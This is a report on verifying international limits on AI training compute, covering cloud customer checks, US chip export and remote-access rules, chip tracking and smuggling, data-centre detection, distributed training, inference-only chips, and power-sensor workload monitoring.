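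A provider can also act on its suspicions by refusing a new customer, holding back extra chips while it asks questions, or suspending an account. A company that sells chips can do none of this after delivery. But a provider that cannot see a customer's code cannot block only the forbidden model. It may have to cut off the customer's lawful work as well, which could shut down a service that many people use. Any law that required such a shutdown would need to include a quick way to appeal.

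Over-reporting should be manageable at 10^26 FLOP, because so few customers can afford such a run that a regulator could read every report. It would be harder to manage at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which about 130 H100s can reach in three months. Many companies and universities can rent that many, and a provider facing a large fine would probably report every such customer.

### American attempts to require it

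In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to combat hacking. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. It would have required American providers, and foreign companies that resold their services, to identify all their foreign customers, but it would not have required any checks on American customers. Heim and colleagues note that critics said the identification requirement would do little against hackers, invade privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

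By then, Chinese companies' use of rented chips had become the main concern. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November that the Senate had not yet passed it. The bill will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January unless the Senate passes it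 first.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without it. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. Companies with a parent in one of those countries count too. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers computing used to train models for such companies, and data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

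The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100, that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. At half that higher speed, as assumed earlier, 760 H100s could complete a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. This is nearly six times the draft treaty's maximum but below the FLOP thresholds in the American bills.

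The rule relies on a chain of customer checks. The chip supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that later takes on a restricted customer must apply for a licence itself.

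The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not an export, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

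Even if the rule survives, it will catch few violations of a general ban on training, because whether it applies depends on where the customer is based. An American company could rent 100,000 chips for a forbidden run without breaking the rule.

### Customers the checks would miss

Heim and colleagues think a developer would have trouble hiding the biggest training runs by splitting them among providers. Each new generation takes roughly ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten large providers, and few exist. Splitting the run would also slow it down. This argument is much weaker for a low threshold, because many small companies can rent out a few dozen chips.

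Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing any others. Providers would use it for customers close to the threshold. They would probably want legal protection first, since competitors who share customer information can face antitrust action. They would also have to know when two different names belong to the same customer.

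Customers can hide who is in charge by using shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Banks have struggled with these for decades. An American rule that took effect in January 2024 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Cloud providers have one advantage over banks because they have so few very large customers that they or the government could investigate each one thoroughly.

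Foreign providers are harder to deal with. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American agents and Singapore police also inspected sites. The Justice Department later took over the criminal case, which was still open in November 2026. A large training run can finish in three months, so an investigation this slow would only help to punish those responsible afterwards.

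Strict rules in one country could also drive customers to another. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. But while almost every government at least claims to oppose money laundering, some may see lax AI rules as a way to attract investment.

The biggest gap is again developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, which are among the few companies that could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP. A cloud provider that has invested heavily in a developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, may also have little incentive to report that developer. Heim and colleagues recommend outside inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and possibly licences for data centres. These measures would leave the government with most of the oversight that the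 banking model was supposed to hand to cloud providers.

### Combining the records

Under another proposal, sometimes called "AML for AI" (AML stands for anti-money laundering), analysts would look for preparations for a large training run by combining purchasing, shipping, company, property and electricity records. This would not depend on a cloud provider.

Suppose a new company with no website imports $4 million of servers, a second company leases an old warehouse and asks for a larger grid connection, and a third advertises for engineers who have run large computing clusters. None of these would seem suspicious alone. But if the company register lists the same director for all three, an analyst has a reason to ask what is in the warehouse.

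Most such discoveries would have innocent explanations, since an ordinary start-up might use separate companies for its property and its equipment. The records are also incomplete because many countries keep customs data and company ownership private. A developer that already has a large data centre could start a prohibited training run without buying or leasing anything new.

Still, this approach avoids the incentive in Takáts's model, because the analysts pay no fine for a missed case and so have no reason to flag everything. It could also use the banks, since a developer with its own data centre may have no cloud provider but still has to pay for its chips. A bank's software might already flag a $4 million payment from a company with no sales.

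## Finding undeclared AI chips and data centres

A developer with its own data centre can avoid cloud providers' checks, but it still needs chips, and almost all AI chips come from a few factories. A verifier can try to count the chips there and track each one to the building where it ends up.

### From the factory to the rack

An AI chip starts as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a silicon wafer. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic chips, the parts that do the calculations. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips use. But TSMC also makes phone processors and many other products, so a count of its wafers would mostly cover those.

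The later steps in chip production are more useful to monitor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic chip, and TSMC does most of the "advanced packaging" that joins the two. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic production, according to figures in *Measured from the feed* (2026). An inspector at a packaging plant would therefore count mostly AI chips.

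The inspector can also check the number of chips a plant reports against the parts it received. Suppose each chip needs five stacks of memory, and a plant that received 500,000 stacks reports making 95,000 chips. Those chips account for 475,000 stacks, so the managers have to show what happened to the other 25,000.

Under the draft treaty, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, because its owner could otherwise declare it broken and repair it later. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for watching factories this closely. It let inspectors stay at the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, where they weighed the vehicles that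 left and x-rayed some of them. But chips, unlike missiles, are small enough to carry out in a bag, so counting them inside the factory matters more than checking what leaves through the gate.

Once chips leave the factory, the evidence is mostly paperwork. Nvidia has sales records, as do the companies that build its chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. Buyers keep records too. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that businesses have a strong reason to declare $10 million of computers to the tax authorities, because they would otherwise lose a large deduction. The tax incentive won't help against a secret government project, but Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified programme bought its chips through a traceable channel.

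Chips already in use are harder to track, as *The Closing Window* (2026) also concludes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

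Violations would still be possible with a nearly complete register. If it listed 99% of those 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be missing. Assuming each is as fast as an H100, they could complete 15 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 1,500 runs of 10^24. The number of missing chips should fall over time if every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years.

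### Location checks

A register goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip without reporting it. One remedy is to use the chips themselves to verify their location.

Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai could not reply that quickly to a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, because light would need 25 milliseconds for the round trip. The owner can slow the reply down, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up.

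This is accurate enough to detect that a chip has left the country. It could not distinguish between two warehouses in the same city, so a verifier looking for a hidden site would still need other evidence.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that if many chips stopped reporting at once, the authorities would know that someone was doing something suspicious. However, many chips would also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Rahman cites figures from Meta, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a million registered chips would have more than 470 failures a day. A verifier would therefore have to look for groups of chips that stop reporting together and stay silent.

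Chips already installed mostly cannot support this kind of tracking yet. Scher and colleagues say that modern AI chips have security features that could support it after a firmware update, but that no such firmware exists and owners could refuse to install it. They suggest bundling the update with essential security patches. Rahman adds that many deployed chips lack the firmware needed for an upgrade and will stay untracked for as long as they are useful. Citing an earlier estimate, Scher and colleagues expect that a mechanism able to withstand covert tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop.

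Stopping ordinary smugglers is easier, though the industry disagrees about how much. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has not said in writing that it could do this, but Congressman Bill Foster says its representatives told him privately that of course they could, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

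### What smugglers got away with

The American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China is the closest thing to a real test of whether anyone can track them.

In November 2025, the Justice Department charged a group with smuggling chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, it charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reported that one of the three was a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. If the charge is right, a senior insider helped to divert the chips, which would be a problem for verifiers because they would want to rely on server makers' sales records.

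Press coverage of both cases describes the routes and the sums involved but does not make clear what first alerted investigators. It could have been a customs record, an informant or a suspicious bank transfer. The prosecutions therefore show that detection is possible, but not which method works.

They also provide little evidence of how many smugglers escape. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had reached China illegally. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the 2025 price, $100 million buys about 3,200 H100s, so eight such deals would cover about 26,000 chips. That is a quarter of the low estimate but less than 3% of the high one, so these figures cannot establish a detection rate.

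Even one of those deals would be serious under the draft treaty, because a cluster of 3,200 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than four days.

Smuggling may also be easier to detect than a secret training project. A developer who wants a hidden cluster only has to buy once, while a smuggler needs a steady supply of customers, and each deal gives an undercover agent another chance to pose as a buyer.

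Congress's answer is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not yet done so.

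The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate some way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted within a year, but the department could choose inspections or company statements instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but never says they must be unannounced. With enough warning, the owner could move the chips before inspectors arrived. The Act also covers only chips outside the United States, so it would not help find secret clusters inside the country.

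### Looking for the building

If the paperwork doesn't reveal a data centre, a verifier can search for the site itself. The operator has to bring in electricity for the chips, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the operator has to remove.

The table compares sites of different sizes. The power figures assume about one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the power used by the rest of the building. The third column uses the same speed as before, and the fourth gives the estimates in the draft treaty's commentary. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of cooling equipment.

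| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty's estimate | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Easy to find | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Probably findable | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Unclear | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Hard below this size | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

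The treaty's timetable follows the third column closely. Monitors would reach sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. If they kept to this timetable, they would find most sites at about the time a forbidden run could finish. Clusters of 16 to 100 chips could take up to two years.

Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from the air. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it gives off enough heat to justify a row of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a large array of them is unusual enough to justify a visit. A site with 1,000 chips no longer stands out in this way. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container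 and uses the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten tested these estimates against a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This agrees well with the treaty's figures, though four is a tiny sample. A verifier also needs to know how often such a program mistakes ordinary buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads.

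Electricity use is a second clue. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less after closing time. Very large sites also need their own transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible too. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

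Power records become less helpful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, but millions of other commercial customers also use about that much power.

The biggest practical trial so far is Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres. Its researchers looked for candidates in public sources, then confirmed them with permits, company documents and satellite images. They have located sites holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 15%. They were looking only for the largest sites and had no power to demand records or enter buildings, so a government should do much better.

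However, the data centres Epoch AI looked for were not hidden. Companies announce their data centres, apply for permits and promote them to investors, and a secret project would do none of this. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but that a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. The 100,000 figure deserves some scepticism, because a site that size would draw around 100 megawatts, which would be extremely hard to hide from a determined intelligence agency. They also stress that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single piece of public research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

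Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites do, but they need permission to fly over, which a government hiding a site will refuse. To find the smallest sites, the draft treaty would rely mainly on sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover purchases and tips from whistleblowers, rather than on overhead images. Governments could also offer to buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored building and use them remotely.

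### Splitting a run among small sites

A developer can split its chips across several sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically combine their results over a network. If every site is below the registration limit, none of them looks illegal on its own.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what this would cost under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site:

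| Training run | Rule it would break or evade | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

The first figure is lower than the $4 million given earlier for 130 chips because Rahman allows about two years for a run instead of 90 days. Distributing training makes it about three times as expensive at 10^25 FLOP. It also makes the model worse, because small sites cannot hold a large model, so the developer trains a small one for too long. On Rahman's figures, the $3.8 billion run would produce a model no better than a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre.

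The estimate for 10^24 FLOP is more reliable than the one for 10^26 because it is closer to what people have already done. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times larger, and Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments even smaller than Covenant-72B. He also assumes that the developer has plenty of fresh training data and that no site falls behind the others. He is confident that distributed runs can cross the thresholds, but much less confident about the exact cost of the largest runs. If a treaty sets a low limit, a small company could afford the hardware to violate it.

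Rahman reviews the possible countermeasures and rejects two that look worse than the others. Capping internet speeds would hurt ordinary households, and monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to work because most of it is encrypted.

**Chip tracking.** Distributed training uses computing power less efficiently than an ordinary run, so a developer needs more chips and has more purchases to hide. Checks on where chips are located would help if most chips supported them. A developer could still combine new, registered chips with older ones that nobody tracks, so a chip register has to include old hardware to be of much use.

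In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to the draft treaty, which had measured clusters only by speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and a site's memory determines how large a model it can hold. The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run by roughly 50%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, said the cost would nearly double. The change would affect few law-abiding users, since a standard eight-chip server has only 640 gigabytes.

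**Challenge inspections** are visits to suspected sites at short notice. Inspectors inside a building can tell within minutes whether it is a data centre, which satellite images cannot establish. They could then check the chips' serial numbers against the register. Short notice matters most for small sites, because 100 chips fit in a container and could be removed overnight, while 100,000 could not.

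The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites about 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022, according to Rahman. At that pace, visiting 10,000 small data centres once each would take more than 500 years, so inspectors need good leads. But if they find one site in a distributed network, its equipment may contain evidence of the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, since some training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

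Investigators could use financial intelligence to detect a large hardware purchase split among many small sites, much as they detect the "structuring" of bank deposits. This should work well at 10^26 FLOP, because few private companies can spend $3.8 billion on hardware unnoticed. It should work less well at 10^24 FLOP, where the hardware costs $1.6 million, because many businesses spend that much on computers for ordinary reasons.

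More sites also mean more technicians who know about them and might talk. Still, Rahman rates none of these measures better than "medium" against a government. His ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried to catch a network like this.

### Chips that cannot train new models

All these searches are hard because the same chip can run an approved model or train a forbidden one. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, during which factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models.

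An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires but inference does not. Some designs would go further and build the weights of one approved model into the circuits. Chips like this already exist, but they sell poorly because a better model usually comes along within months. If nobody were training new frontier models, that drawback would disappear. Three of the people behind the proposal wrote in Mint that the old chips would be phased out as production of the new ones grew. Researchers might still use some of the old chips for declared projects under international supervision.

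Until then, verifiers would have to find the old chips and check that nobody was training on them. The authors think this is manageable because the violation they worry about is so large. Fithian says training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, probably took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, that comes to at least 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. Training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips, and sites that big are easy to see.

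But they may not stay that big for ten years. Suppose a developer needs 300,000 chips today. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, 3,700 would be enough after four years. Rahman assumes that strict limits on research would slow the improvement to 50% a year, in which case the number would fall to about 5,200 after ten years. Satellites begin to miss data centres with so few chips, which is why the authors say the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

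A pause in training would not entirely stop capabilities from improving either. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a compute threshold can sometimes match frontier models if it uses more computing power to answer, for example by making many attempts at a problem. Cheap, fast inference chips would make this more affordable. The proposal would allow this use of computing power, but only for approved models.

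Smaller companies have another complaint, which they made about an "AI freeze" in general before this proposal appeared. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his institute is six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that under a freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market (WKAR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). The hardwired pause proposal accepts that the leading developers could become privileged monopolists, and says that regulators would have to stop them from exploiting their position.

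The plan also requires both the United States and China to keep wanting a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long two rivals could sustain one. During a pause, the supply of computing power keeps growing, so a secret project would need less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but both are far short of ten years. Inference-only chips would do much to stop the catch-up time from shrinking, because new factories would no longer add to the world's training capacity. However, the millions of older chips could still train models until they wore out or inspectors removed them.

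## Live monitoring of what a data centre is computing

Until inference-only chips replace today's chips, a verifier who has found a data centre has to work out whether it is training models or only running them. Researchers are testing sensors that could raise an alert within seconds or minutes. These sensors have to perform workload classification, which means using measurements to identify what kind of job a computer is running.

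### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run moves in steps. In each step, every chip works through its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then swap results over the network so that they all make the same change, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Chips draw about 30% less power while they communicate than while they calculate. Because thousands of chips switch between calculating and communicating at the same time, the power use of the whole building rises and falls about once a second.

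Inference doesn't follow a regular cycle shared by all the chips, because customers send requests at any time and the servers constantly add new requests and drop finished ones. Reading a long question, known as prefill, takes a burst of heavy calculation. Writing the answer, known as decode, is lighter work in which the chips mostly wait for data from memory. An inference site's power use can fluctuate as much as a training site's, but it does so irregularly.

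On a single chip, training also looks different from inference. After the first pass through the model, the chip makes a second pass to work out how the weights should change. This second pass takes twice as much calculation as the first, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. Each training step ends with an update of the weights, when memory speed limits the chip and its power use briefly dips.

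### A meter on the power line

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the one-second rhythm with a power meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a whole building. The verifier would own the meter and seal it against tampering, and the readings would not pass through any chip or software that the operator controls.

The rhythm is hard to find because it drifts. One overheating chip or busy network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours, so a program that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency soon loses the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues used a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint signal as its frequency changes.

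The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It divides each strength by the median for that piece and takes the natural logarithm, so an ordinary frequency gets a value near zero and one that stands out gets a high value. It then picks one frequency in each piece, which gives a path through the recording, and scores the path:

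score = (sum of the 36 values − frequency steps moved along the way) ÷ 36

In an invented example, a training run's rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a path that follows the rhythm scores about 3 points per piece. If the run slows down and the rhythm moves by two frequency steps, the path loses 2 points once and then continues to score about 3 per piece. Inference also produces some strong values, but they are scattered across the frequencies, so a path that jumps between them loses most of the points it gains. A standard technique called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best of the roughly 10^49 possible paths without trying them all.

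The program raises an alert when the best score passes a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would pass it by chance. Those recordings included some small training and fine-tuning jobs, which together made up a tenth of the load, so the method tolerates a little background training.

In simulated power data, the tracking method detected every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% when it drifted most. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracking method still detected them all.

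A fairly simple meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and each reading averages the power over at most half a second. Detection falls to 32% if each reading covers a full second, because it then includes both the high and the low part of the cycle, and to 33% if the meter takes only one reading a second. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

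### From five minutes to a day

Even a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period would produce nearly three false alarms a day at a lawful site, because a day has 288 such periods. A thousand lawful sites would produce almost 2,900 a day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many periods. After each period, the program estimates p, the share of lawful recordings that would score at least as high, and multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p). A score that a quarter of lawful recordings reach leaves the total unchanged, and a lower score shrinks it. A score that only one in 400 reach multiplies it by ten. The program raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, which takes at least ten minutes. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of lawful work. At that rate, a thousand sites would together produce one or two a day, which inspectors could follow up.

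### What hiding the rhythm costs

An operator who knows how the method works could try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises at 46 strengths, and the tracking method still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those strengths. The most effective disguise was a very irregular training schedule, which hid 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the combined test caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

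The irregular schedule kept the chips just as busy, but the model learned less from the same amount of work. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model this way, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and still needed 81% more after careful tuning. Another irregular schedule needed 267% more, and the combined test detected every run using that schedule within six hours.

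Monitoring a run for a week adds little to the 87% chance of discovering it on the first day. Of the 200 simulated runs, 26 escaped, and in 25 of those the evidence was not growing on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. Whether a run escapes depends mainly on how fast its rhythm is, which doesn't change from day to day in the simulation.

Needing 93% more compute would raise the hardware cost of a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP from $4 million to almost $8 million, or stretch the run to nearly six months. This might deter a small company, but a government could easily afford it. The 93% figure is uncertain, because the test model had only 30 million weights and nobody has repeated the experiment at anything near the scale of a frontier model.

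### Reasons for caution

No one has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues generated their training data with a published model of power use that other researchers built to study the stability of the electricity grid. Those researchers took the model's settings from published measurements, but could not compare its results with measurements from a real facility because companies keep these secret. The part that simulates inference is newer and has not been compared with real recordings either. If real inference is more regular than simulated inference, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%.

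Equipment and workloads other than training can also have a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power-management system of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cycles about 0.4 times per second whenever the load varies. A company using inference to process a huge batch of documents overnight might also run its chips in regular cycles. A verifier could list the known rhythms at each site and ignore them, but an operator who learned the list could move the training rhythm to one of those frequencies.

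A battery between the chips and the meter could hide the rhythm completely by charging during the low part of each cycle and discharging during the high part. Some sites may install such batteries innocently, because grid operators dislike large loads that swing every second. A meter between the battery and the chips would still detect the rhythm, and so would one on the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

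A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on A100s and calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, that hidden work was 116% of the machine's capacity in its declared number format, a figure that can exceed 100% because chips compute faster in lower-precision formats. An operator who carefully matched the expected energy use could actually hide at least 41%.

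Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit drops to 5.9%. If the same figure held at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the work of 5,900 of them, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in two days.

### Sensors next to the chips

A sensor inside the server can pick up much finer detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including idling. A classifier trained on these recordings separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

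Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the others, and it caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. The fourth, which changed only a small part of the model and mixed the changes with a lot of inference, was caught 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during a weight update raised that to at least 98%.

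This approach works only if the verifier can guess roughly what a disguise will look like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this guesswork by recording only the work that the operator has declared and flagging everything else. In Kimpson's test on an H200 with a similar probe, the monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds.

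It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips would have more than 100 false alarms an hour. Nearly all of the 8.8 hours were idle time, so the rate for a busy chip is even less certain. The half hour of actual inference is compatible with a rate anywhere from zero to about six false alarms an hour per chip. The verifier would probably have to combine readings from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

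The method also depends on honest recordings. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work, the monitor may treat training as normal and not flag it. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, make them over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still flags it. This test training has to resemble the declared work closely, because a faulty monitor may still flag ordinary training but miss training disguised as the declared work.

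The cheapest option uses sensors that AI chips already have. Nvidia chips report their own power use, temperature, memory use and a few other figures, which software can read once a second without slowing the chip down. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these figures from nine types of chip and built a classifier that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training and improved the classifier.

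The improved classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, which is how anyone would train a large model. The disguises that were hardest to detect ran on a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari designed them with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Detection rates for these ranged from 43% to 87% when the classifier had no examples of the disguise.

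It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At a site with 100,000 chips doing inference, this could mean 3,000 flagged chips at any moment. Looking for groups of chips that stay flagged together would help, since a real training run occupies many chips for weeks.

| Sensor | Undisguised training detected | Hardest disguise | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
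| Meter on the facility's power line | 96–100% in five minutes | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day | Power cable of the rack or building | Simulated data |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | 94–100% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Inside of every monitored server | One chip |
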